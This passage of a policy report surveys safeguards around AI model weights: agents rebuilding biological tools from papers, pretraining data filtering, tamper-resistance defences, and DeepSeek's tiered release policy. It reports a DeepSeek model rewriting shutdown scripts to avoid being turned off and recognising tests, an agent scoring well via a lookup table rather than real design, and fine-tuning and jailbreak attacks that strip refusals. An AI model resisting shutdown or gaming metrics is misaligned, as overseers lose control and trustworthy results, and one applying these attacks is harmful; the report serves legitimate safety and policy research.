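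The teacher's safeguards limit what a distiller can collect. Someone who asks Fable 5 about designing viruses gets an answer from a weaker model, and a student trained on that answer gains only the weaker model's knowledge. This protection is weaker for hacking, which draws heavily on general programming and reasoning. The agencies say the Chinese companies were after those skills, which a provider can't withhold without ruining its product. A distiller may therefore gain much of the dangerous ability by asking only harmless questions.

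### Rebuilding a tool from its paper

A developer who keeps a model's weights and code private may still publish a paper that explains how the model works. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reported a test of whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from such papers. According to AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), some developers withhold details to limit misuse, but this may not work if others can reverse-engineer the tool.

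*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents could rebuild three tools. ProteinMPNN proposes a sequence of building blocks for a protein of a given shape. RFdiffusion3 designs protein structures, and the test covered only its simplest function. The third, which the team does not name, designs molecules, and its developer has never released the code. Each agent got the training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor, no internet access, and either the paper's abstract or its full text. The researchers scored each rebuilt tool on one measure, as a percentage of the original's score. The table shows averages over three attempts with the full text.

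| Agent | Unnamed molecule tool | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7% | 109.5% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.6% (copied known proteins) |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2% | 92.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 99.9% | 76.7% | 18.2% |

An attempt cost about $13 to $31 on average, depending on the tool. The agent could score above 100% without building a better tool, because it could focus on the one measure being scored, while the original developers had wider aims.

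No agent clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol's high score came from a lookup table of known protein structures, which defeats the purpose of a design tool. Claude Opus 5 reached 60% in its best attempt, but its proteins contained none of the folded sheets found in nearly all of the original's designs. The time limit may explain these failures as much as the agents' abilities do, since RFdiffusion3's own training code scored zero when the researchers ran it under the same limits.

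ProteinMPNN's code has been public for years, so the agents may have remembered parts of it. A language model that screened the records found signs of recall in 17 of 24 attempts on ProteinMPNN, but in only three of 24 on the unnamed tool. The unnamed tool is therefore the better guide to what happens when a developer withholds the code. But it was also the simplest of the three tools, and its test, whether the designed molecules were chemically valid, was so easy that all four agents scored about 100% with the abstract alone. The result shows that agents can rebuild one function of a simple secret tool, but it is much weaker evidence about a secret tool as complex as RFdiffusion3.

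### Managed access after the rebuilding test

Managed access is the biologists' version of trusted access. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose several tiers of access to keep malicious users away from risky tools and give the developer a basis for overseeing everyone else's use. Someone who rebuilds a tool can use it without vetting or oversight.

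Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that withholding code does not guarantee control over what a tool can do, and they suggest looking at controls on data. Their agents were given the training data ready-made, and a tool whose developer keeps that data private would be harder to rebuild. Withholding the full paper would have helped less. When the agents had only the abstract, the average score on ProteinMPNN fell from 92.2% to 84.5%, and the average on the unnamed tool didn't fall.

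*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by the research organisation GovAI, draws a more favourable conclusion about managed access from the same trend. It argues that coding agents can fine-tune downloadable biological models to recover abilities that the developers had tried to leave out, which makes it more important to verify who uses the powerful models. The two views are largely compatible. Fine-tuning a strong model is much easier than rebuilding it, so restricting its weights removes the easier route, but rebuilding simple tools from public data now takes little effort too.

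Providers of coding agents can also create an obstacle. The team tried to include Claude Fable 5, but it refused the task. However, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T are open-weight models, so people can run their own copies without a provider's consent. Kimi K3 did nearly as well as Claude Opus 5 on the unnamed tool.

The two tools that the agents reproduced needed far less computing power than the largest models do, as Muthupandiyan and colleagues acknowledge, so these results don't mean that an agent could rebuild Mythos 5 for $30. Rebuilding a frontier language model would take a very large budget for data and computing, and the developers with such a budget are already competing to catch up.

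### How many months restriction buys

Most people would probably get an equivalent of a closed model by waiting for someone to publish one. In AISI's 2026 results on cybersecurity tasks, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A joint evaluation by AISI and its US counterpart found that Kimi K3 also trailed the leading US closed models.

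If the same lag applied to Fable 5, which came out on 9 June 2026, an open-weight model with similar hacking ability would appear between October 2026 and January 2027. This projection is based on only a few models and covers only cybersecurity. The lag could be longer or shorter in biology. Models with equal test scores may also differ in how useful they are to a criminal.

The lag would grow if developers who now publish their best weights stopped, or if governments stopped them. If distillation explains much of the catching up, detecting it better would also lengthen the lag. A theft could end the protection much sooner, though at first only the thieves would have the model. Once an open equivalent appears, secrecy no longer protects that level of ability, but a new lag begins with the company's next model.

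How much those months help depends on what defenders do with them. Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview from April, two months before the public got Fable 5, and a software company can find and fix many flaws in half a year. Defences against an engineered disease, such as new vaccines, usually take longer, so the same delay probably helps less there.

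## Protections meant to hold after the weights are public

Users of an open-weight model can leave out any safeguard that isn't built into the weights. A little fine-tuning also undoes most refusal training and unlearning, so researchers have looked for safeguards that are harder to remove. The best results so far come from filtering dangerous material out of the training data. In one set of experiments, language models trained this way still resisted learning hazardous biology after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. In another, however, less than $80 of computing restored nearly all the ability that protein models had lost through filtering. Methods that train a finished model to resist fine-tuning have mostly failed when other researchers attacked them.

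### Leaving material out of the training data

A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, the long first round of training on a collection of text. Data filtering removes text on a dangerous subject from that collection before pretraining starts. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject from the beginning, whereas unlearning often leaves the knowledge in the weights.

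EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, argues in a blog post called *Deep Ignorance* that suppressing knowledge after training can plausibly work only when every user goes through an interface the developer monitors. Its researchers worked with AISI and the University of Oxford to test filtering the training data as an alternative, and a paper of the same name describes the experiments (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025).

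The filter had two stages. First, a program searched every pretraining document for terms that a language model had picked out of 24,453 documents related to hazardous biology. About 92% contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 examples, then processed the rest to separate documents about the hazardous subject from those that merely mentioned a pathogen. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

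For pretraining, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search flagged, 8.42% of the total. This must have discarded a lot of harmless science, but the resulting models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

A filter can also work on smaller pieces of text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens about medicine, which served as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. A classifier set $m_t$ to 0 if token $x_t$ was medical and 1 if it was not, and training minimised

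$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

so the model got no practice at predicting medical words. In a stricter version, a blank marker replaced each medical token, so the model never saw it. With the stricter version, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering whole documents made the model's training on medicine only about 30 times less efficient. Both kinds of filtering had a bigger effect on larger models.

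Companies have had mixed results from filtering dangerous material out of training data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of Anthropic models. This cut the models' advantage over random guessing by 33% on a test of harmful abilities. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that the filtering of OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. It adds that companies rarely publish how much they removed, which makes it hard to tell why one filter works better than another.

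### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues used the WMDP biology questions to measure their models' knowledge, but first found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for guessing. Some scores in other unlearning studies may therefore reflect test-taking tricks as well as biology. The team dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they never showed the model the options together and instead checked which answer it rated most likely. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

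The team then fine-tuned the models on two passes through the 24,453 documents, a total of 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance at the end. They withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as unfiltered models protected by representation rerouting, the method that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the rerouting but taught the filtered models no hazardous biology.

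Disturbing the models' activations worked better than the other attacks, but it raised scores only on the multiple-choice version. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this attack made the models better at multiple-choice questions in general. That explanation fits the difference between the two tests but remains unproven.

O'Brien and colleagues also admit that 10,000 steps is not a lot in absolute terms. Anyone with the equipment and skill to run 100 steps can run more. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of these fine-tuning runs would cost about $50. They treat that as the price of restoring the lost performance, but O'Brien and colleagues report that the models were still resistant to the fine-tuning after 10,000 steps, so full recovery would presumably cost more.

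O'Brien and colleagues think that good training text may be a bigger obstacle than computing power, citing the more than $200,000 that WMDP cost. That figure also covers the test questions, which an attacker wouldn't need. But text with truly dangerous details might be harder to find than the related material in WMDP. Nobody has measured how much effort an attacker would need to assemble the text.

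### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model that doesn't know a fact can still use it when someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. Although filtering had removed the relevant knowledge from the filtered models, they answered well when they received the matching summary with each question.

Adding representation rerouting to the filtered models helped because it disrupted their processing of hazardous text, even when the prompt contained the answer. But an attacker with the weights could fine-tune the model and then put the text in the prompt, and no combination of defences withstood both steps together.

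How much this matters depends on what the attacker has. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who already has the right paper can read it without a model. But a model can still help a beginner understand the paper or combine it with others, and an AI agent can search for papers itself. According to Casper and colleagues, no one had directly tested whether a large model that knows a subject is better at finding and using such material than one that doesn't. If a model's prior knowledge makes little difference, filtering will offer less protection as agents get better at research.

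This weakness could be useful to a company that hosts its model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting a filtered model to a database of sensitive papers only for trusted users. The weights would then contain less for a thief to recover, and the company could still serve approved biologists.

### Viral proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. Protein language models learn by guessing hidden letters in such strings, and researchers use them to predict how mutations affect a protein. Developers usually publish the models' weights. Wei, Siegel and Henderson explain in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that developers rely on filtering training data to prevent misuse of biological models. The makers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells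 have nuclei, including animals and plants).

Maiwald and colleagues tested how well such filtering lasts in a study that AISI published in October 2026. They trained versions of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, with between 8 million and 3 billion weights. They trained some on a full database of proteins and others on a database with all viral proteins removed. The strictest filter also removed non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones.

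The filtering mainly affected performance on viral proteins. One test compared the models' ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, where a correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement. For viral proteins, the correlation was 0.196 higher for the largest unfiltered model than for the smallest. For models trained without viral proteins, the gain was 0.071, or 36% as much. On non-viral proteins, the filtered models gained 99% as much as the unfiltered ones.

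The effect varied widely across viruses, though. Most of the loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For the influenza family, filtering lowered the largest model's correlation by only 0.018 on average. A developer who filtered the data mainly because of influenza would have gained almost nothing on this test.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins left out of their training, until each did as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. At 3 billion weights, recovering the ability to guess hidden letters in viral proteins took 12 to 20 hours on one data-centre chip and cost $47 to $79. Recovering mutation prediction took less computing, which would cost roughly $16 to $23 at the same rate. Smaller models cost less to restore. Even the largest model tested was cheap to restore, but the cost could become an obstacle for much larger models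 if it keeps rising with size.

Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original gap on viral proteins, although the same training also improved the unfiltered model. An attacker might therefore gain part of the missing capability without any viral data.

AISI describes filtering in these models as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". The evidence is limited because Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and measured predictions about proteins, which may not translate into an ability to cause harm.

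### Why one filter lasted longer

The two studies put filtered models through attacks of similar cost and got different results.

| | Language models | Protein models |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 6.9 billion weights | 3 billion weights |
| Share of training data removed | 8.42% of pretraining documents | Up to 4.8% of entries |
| Data used in the attack | 24,453 related documents | Proteins from the removed viral families |
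| Length of the attack | 305 million tokens | Up to 1.3 billion tokens |
| Estimated cost of computing | About $50 | $47 to $79 |
| Measure of success | Correct answers to biology questions | Matching an unfiltered model |
| Result | Substantial resistance | Recovery |

The amount of computing doesn't explain the difference. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so the attack on the language models used roughly

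$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^9) \times (3.05 \times 10^8) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{19}$$

operations. The largest protein model needed between $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ and $2.4 \times 10^{19}$. But because the protein model was smaller, the same computing paid for more training data. It could learn from about four times as many tokens, with less than half as many weights to adjust.

The attacks also differed in how much of the filtered data they could restore. Protein sequences are in public databases, so Maiwald and colleagues could restore what the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues restored far less. If the removed documents were of average length, the filter took about 42 billion tokens out of the main pretraining collection, while the attack used about 150 million, not counting repeats. Much of the removed text was probably irrelevant to the questions, but some of it may have been background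 that the model needed in order to learn from the rest.

An attacker also only had to restore a modest ability in the protein models, because ESM-2 is relatively poor at predicting viral proteins even without filtering. Predicting a protein's amino acids may also depend on patterns that a model relearns quickly, whereas biology questions often require separate facts. This last explanation is a guess, and no experiment has isolated it from the others.

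Rathi and Radford found that filtered language models can also recover when given plenty of relevant text and judged by the same measure, which suggests that the difference isn't simply between proteins and language. They fine-tuned their filtered models on medical papers until all of them predicted such text as well as unfiltered models did. At 1.8 billion weights, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU unlearning, while undoing the strictest token filtering took 13 times as many. Giving O'Brien and colleagues' models all of the removed documents back would better test how long their protection lasts.

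If data is the main obstacle, developers and governments could try to restrict the data as well as the models. Maiwald and colleagues found some support for this. Models mostly lost ability on the virus families missing from their training data, and learning from other families did not make up for the loss. But restrictions would come too late for sequences that are already public. GovAI concludes that when the data is public, filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't stop them.

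### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

The second approach starts with a finished model and tries to make later fine-tuning fail. TAR, which resisted retraining in the unlearning experiments but left the model barely able to converse, does this by simulating the attack during training. The trainer fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would, measures how well the copy performs the harmful task, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would work less well. The trainer also uses other examples to preserve the model's useful abilities.

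In simplified form, the trainer looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{keep}}(\theta) \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{a \in A}\big[L_{\text{harm}}(a(\theta))\big].$$

Here $A$ is the set of rehearsed attacks and $a(\theta)$ is the model after attack $a$. The first loss measures errors on useful tasks, the second measures errors on the harmful task, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The weakness is that protection against the attacks in $A$ doesn't guarantee protection against others. A real attacker can use other data, train for longer or change the step size.

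Casper and colleagues write that the inventors of these protections often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but that outside teams have found the best ones last only several hundred training steps. In 2025, technical staff at AISI wrote in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that dozens of examples could undo current methods within minutes. They rated careful selection of training data among the most important protections for open-weight models.

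Differences between published tests made these defences hard to compare. TamperBench, which appeared in February 2026, applies the same attacks and scoring to all of them. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used it to run nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights. For each model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than a tenth. They measured harmfulness from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which FAR.AI also used to test fine-tuning services.

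The table shows average scores for the six attacks that fine-tuned models on harmful data.

| Attack | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning with competing objectives | 0.84 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 0.82 |
| Fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with a hidden trigger | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning in other languages | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with a change of style | 0.76 |

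Jailbreak-tuning trains a model to give in to a particular kind of jailbreak prompt, as FAR.AI did with GPT-4o and other hosted models. The version in the first row, which sets the model's helpfulness against its refusal training, was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models. But the averages are close, so an attacker would lose little by choosing plain fine-tuning. Two of the other three attacks fine-tuned the model on harmless data, which also weakened refusals. The third disturbed the model's internal representations and had a fairly mild effect on the larger models.

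Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 after at least one attack. Five of them were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to withstand various kinds of attack. The worst attack on the ordinary version raised its score to 0.88. TAR lowered that by 0.12, the clearest improvement among the five, but the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the ordinary one.

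Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four of them (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, which is no better than guessing on a test with up to ten options, but average harmfulness still stayed at 0.70 or more. Damage that severe might make a model's answers useless to an attacker, but it would also make the model useless to everyone else.

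A further test showed how much a defence's apparent strength depends on the attack. When the researchers limited an attacker to 64 steps and made only 2% of the training data harmful, a carefully tuned version of Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, every tuned defence they tried still allowed a score of at least 0.82.

TamperBench did not test data filtering, so its scores don't show how filtering compares with these defences. It also tested mostly small models, but fine-tuning raised the scores of two larger undefended ones, with 32 and 70 billion weights, to 0.86 and 0.93.

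### Facts, general skills and behaviour

Most of the evidence for filtering comes from subjects with a large body of specialised facts. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended filtering to virology, cybersecurity papers, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a little-used programming language. The effect of filtering grew with model size, up to five billion weights, while other abilities stayed largely intact.

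They also developed an alternative that needs only one training run. Each sensitive subject gets a small module of extra weights, and training on text about that subject mainly updates its module. A developer could delete the modules before publishing the model and keep a complete version for vetted users. This worked about as well as filtering when every document had a correct label, and better when half the labels were missing. With half missing, the model without its modules predicted text on the restricted subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while a filtered model matched an ordinary one 85% of the way through. But the researchers attacked the models with only about half a million tokens per subject, about 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used.

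How long filtering lasts varies even among factual subjects. Casper and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that it lasts longer when it removes a whole scientific field than when it removes a niche topic within one. This may be because a model that knows the rest of the field needs few examples to learn the missing topic, although they don't establish that as the cause. But removing the whole field would also remove knowledge that legitimate researchers need.

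There is much less evidence for general skills. Roland and colleagues could remove Lisp and keep other programming languages, but this doesn't mean that a developer could remove hacking and keep programming. They measured how well their models predicted text, not whether the models could find or exploit flaws in software. They acknowledge clean separation may be impossible when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one. Casper and colleagues call the separation of offensive hacking from defensive security an open question. Separating these two seems unlikely to work well, because a model that can find a bug to fix it already has much of what it needs to exploit one.

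O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which models trained without toxic or harmful text were sometimes easier to push into toxic or harmful behaviour. They speculate that a model needs little precise knowledge to be abusive or to comply with a harmful request, so removing examples can't make it incapable of either. It may even need some examples to recognise what it should avoid. Filtering out factual knowledge, by contrast, doesn't have to interfere with refusal training. Rathi and Radford found that after the same training, the model with the strictest token filtering refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one.

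Training data has to be filtered before pretraining, so a developer can't add this protection to a model that people have already downloaded. Filtering also does little to stop a determined attacker while an equally capable unfiltered model is available.

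## DeepSeek's separate approvals for hosted models and downloadable weights

Few protections still work once someone has downloaded a model's weights, so the decision whether to publish them is one of the developer's main safeguards. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek explained how it will make that decision. Approval to offer a model on its website or through its API doesn't include approval to publish the weights. Its most capable models must also have a documented safety margin before anyone can download them. But DeepSeek decides how much margin is enough, and it has not committed to publishing the full analysis.

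### Two approvals and three tiers

DeepSeek's 12-page policy summary covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The Beijing News reporter 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, explains that loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model. In each area, DeepSeek's evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

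The answer to the last question can differ between a hosted model and a downloaded one. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) explains that the filters on DeepSeek's servers don't come with the weights. DeepSeek will therefore turn those filters off when it tests each model it plans to publish.

The company then compares the model with its competitors. Let $c_d$ be the model's ability in risk area $d$, $O_d$ that of the strongest open-weight model, and $F_d$ that of the leading models available only through an interface. The conditions below come mainly from *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, by the technology reporter 程 (2026).

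| Tier | Ability in the risk area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | $c_d < O_d$ | Complete the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | $O_d \le c_d < F_d$ | Analyse the risk against its red lines, apply safeguards, consider a staged release and get its ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | $c_d \ge F_d$ | Document a safety margin below its red lines and get the committee's approval |

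A model can be at L1 for manipulation and L3 for cyberattacks. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), reaching L3 in any one area triggers the strictest rule. That makes sense for a download, because a developer can't publish the weights and hold back only the hacking ability. On a hosted service, the developer can block one subject and leave the rest available, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.

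The limits move as other companies release models. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test, the leading closed model scores 80, and DeepSeek's new model scores 70, which puts it in L2. If another company then publishes the weights of a model that scores 75, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 without becoming any safer. A reasonable argument for this is that a criminal who can already download the stronger model gains little from the weaker one. But if every developer used the same rule, a series of small steps could make far more dangerous models public than any of them would have released at once.

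DeepSeek partly addresses this problem. According to 程, its risk estimates must include the risk a release adds, both by itself and cumulatively, along with severity, likelihood and uncertainty. That could draw attention to a series of small increases, although the cumulative figure doesn't determine the tier.

### Who decides and how much margin is enough

DeepSeek's new ethics committee oversees the policy and must give its approval before DeepSeek publishes any L2 or L3 model. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee will have at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts when necessary, but DeepSeek staff make the decision.

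Some of those people work on products that benefit from a release. DeepSeek does require the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of those that manage releases, according to ChinaTechNews. That should make it harder for a release manager to influence a test result, but the committee can still interpret the result generously. 刘 also questions whether companies will keep their own safety commitments when these conflict with their commercial interests.

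The most important undefined term is the safety margin. In simple terms, if $R$ is the most risk DeepSeek will accept and $r$ is the risk that remains after safeguards, the margin is

$$m = R - r.$$

DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and gives no fixed numerical limits, so outsiders don't know $R$ or how large $m$ has to be. 程 lists measuring this margin among the industry's unsolved problems. Precise numbers might suggest more certainty than anyone has about a rare disaster, but without them two committees could reach opposite decisions from the same evidence.

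Outsiders will get a model card with each release. In this document, which describes the model, DeepSeek must confirm that it completed the assessment, summarise the results and explain why it is releasing the model. ChinaTechNews notes that the company doesn't commit to publishing the full margin analysis for L3 models.

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). For L2 models, it must prefer safeguards that still work after release. Few such safeguards exist. The most promising is filtering the training data, which DeepSeek would have to do long before the committee sees the finished model.

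After publication, DeepSeek plans to follow public reports and research about its models and collect feedback, though what it learns can improve only later releases. Its terms of use are also meant to cover the main harms, but it publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, which by itself does not restrict how people use them.

### A test with and without guardrails

A week before the policy appeared, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) showed how much a DeepSeek model's behaviour can depend on safeguards outside the weights. DeepSeek had asked Concordia, which works on AI safety in China, to test the model. Concordia designed and ran the tests for a fee agreed in advance, and DeepSeek could not change or veto the findings.

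One test measured how often the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off. It did so in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them, a 70% reduction. Concordia's summary doesn't identify whose guardrails these were, but ChinaTechNews describes them as the provider's.

Concordia advises caution about these figures because the model often recognised that it was being tested. It may have treated the shutdown as a puzzle, or behaved better than it would have unobserved. The difference between 40% and 12% is probably more reliable than either figure, provided the model recognised the test about as often in both conditions. Hosting the model reduced the problem, but the guarded rate of 12% still isn't low.

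Concordia's jailbreak tests are better evidence about attackers than the shutdown test, which didn't involve anyone trying to misuse the model. When the testers adapted their attacks to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the subject. Guardrails improved its robustness by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology, but an attacker who downloads the model can run it without them.

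A separate approval for hosted models makes a difference only if DeepSeek uses its control of the servers to stop attacks that bypass the models' built-in safeguards. In May 2026, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reported that low-skilled attackers had bypassed those safeguards in an earlier V4 Pro 98% to 100% of the time in every subject tested. One method was a public jailbreak written for the previous model, which still worked unchanged for anyone with API access. Concordia found that safety had improved substantially by the version it tested.

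Concordia's results also show a gap in the tiers. The model's dangerous abilities were below those of the strongest open-weight models in every area tested, so it would probably be in L1 for all of them under the new policy. DeepSeek could then publish the weights without the committee's approval, even though the model resists jailbreaks poorly without guardrails. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put an earlier version of V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. If DeepSeek's next models are as far behind, the L3 rule won't often apply to them.

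### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Testing the model with its filters off doesn't show the most that someone could do with the weights. Concordia tested the model only through an API, so its refusal training was still in place. An attacker who downloaded the weights could fine-tune the model to remove most of that training and to make it better at a dangerous task.

OpenAI tried to estimate that danger before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace and colleagues) describes how OpenAI trained its own model for misuse. For biology, it used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and gave the model a web browser. For hacking, it trained the model to work as an agent on security exercises that required breaking into practice systems.

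They then compared the retrained gpt-oss with other models. It did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk threshold in both subjects. It may have been slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models, but it didn't substantially advance what such models could do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The test is more demanding than turning off the filters, but it gives only a lower bound on what a modified model can do, since other people may find modifications that OpenAI didn't try. OpenAI has more skill and computing power than most attackers, so it probably missed little in August 2025. The gap could grow as people find better training methods or connect the model to better tools. A company that hosts its model can repeat the test every few months and add safeguards if the result gets worse. A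 company that has released the weights can also repeat the test, but it can't act on the result in the same way.

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes DeepSeek's tests without filters as reflecting how other people could run the model. Those people could also fine-tune it. If DeepSeek only turns off the filters, it will learn how the model behaves for a casual user but not what a determined attacker could train it to do. For an L3 model, the safety margin would be much more informative if DeepSeek measured it after harmful fine-tuning.

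### Government rules for published weights

DeepSeek describes its policy as an internal framework, and its own committee, not a regulator, approves the release of weights. The policy fits the tiered approach China already takes in its 2023 interim measures on generative AI, which call for supervision according to category and level of risk. The measures cover services offered to the public in China, so they apply more directly to DeepSeek's website than to its downloadable weights.

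A non-binding Chinese governance framework from September 2025 proposes grading AI risks by a system's setting, its level of intelligence and the scale of its use. The provider of a hosted service can track all three. A developer that publishes weights knows roughly how capable the model is but not where or how widely others will use it, so a grade given at release could soon be wrong.

DeepSeek's list of risks also closely resembles the one in the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. The main difference is that the European list includes radiological and nuclear risks alongside chemical and biological ones. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the models pose systemic risk. A developer who publishes the weights of a very capable model must therefore still assess its dangers.

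In its 2024 report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) considered whether the government should restrict the publication of weights, monitor the risks and prepare to act, or leave publication alone and perhaps promote it. The NTIA recommended monitoring. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time, but also too little to rule them out for future models.

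The NTIA judged risk by what open weights add to the risks from closed models and other existing technology. DeepSeek's comparison with other open-weight models applies the same idea more narrowly. Both approaches have difficulty with a series of small increases in risk. Monitoring has another difficulty, because by the time the government has evidence that a published model is dangerous, it may be able to restrict only the next one.

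Export controls do little to restrict weights that are already public. US export rules generally don't cover published technology. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule controlling the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. Even without that exemption, the rule could not have recalled copies already on computers abroad, and US controls can do little to stop a Chinese company from publishing its own model.

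A government has much more power over a hosted model than over one with published weights, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed. After weights are published, governments can still regulate companies that host the model or limit the supply of chips needed to run it on a large scale, but these measures affect large businesses more than a small group running one private copy.

### Control against outside scrutiny

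Supporters of restriction value being able to monitor a model and withdraw it after release. A company permanently gives up most of that ability when it publishes the weights. Mistakenly withholding weights is easier to correct, because the company can publish them a few months later.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to weights concentrates control and weakens outside scrutiny. The suspension of Fable 5 supports the first point, since one government order cut off every user for almost three weeks. DeepSeek makes a related argument that open weights reduce dependence on any single point of failure. Open weights also let organisations keep sensitive data on their own machines. If DeepSeek withholds the weights of its best models, customers who can't send data to its servers will have to use weaker ones.

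Research on safety fine-tuning supports the second point. Arditi and colleagues could find the refusal direction, and Che and colleagues could tamper with 65 unlearned models, because other companies had published weights. Outsiders can't repeat those experiments on Claude or GPT models without the developer's help. If no capable model had open weights, the public would know much less about how easily safety training can be removed.

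But researchers don't need the most dangerous model's weights for every experiment. They made most of these discoveries on small models that add little to what criminals can already do. A policy like DeepSeek's, which makes weaker models easy to publish and stronger ones hard, would preserve much of that research. However, findings from a model with eight billion weights may not hold for one a hundred times larger, which is the one people most need to understand.

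The case for openness is therefore strongest at L1, where withholding a model would deny researchers and businesses its benefits while denying attackers very little. At L3, a release would give attackers something they couldn't otherwise download, and nobody could undo it. Restricting an L3 model seems justified until the developer has tested it after harmful fine-tuning, even though the protection may last only until another company publishes an equivalent model.

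### Deeper access for auditors

Casper and colleagues argue that query-only access is not enough for a rigorous AI audit. An auditor who can only send prompts may miss failures that gradients would help find, and can't look inside the model to learn why it behaved as it did. Fine-tuning can reveal dangerous abilities that don't normally appear in the model's behavior, as it later did in Che and colleagues' unlearning experiments.

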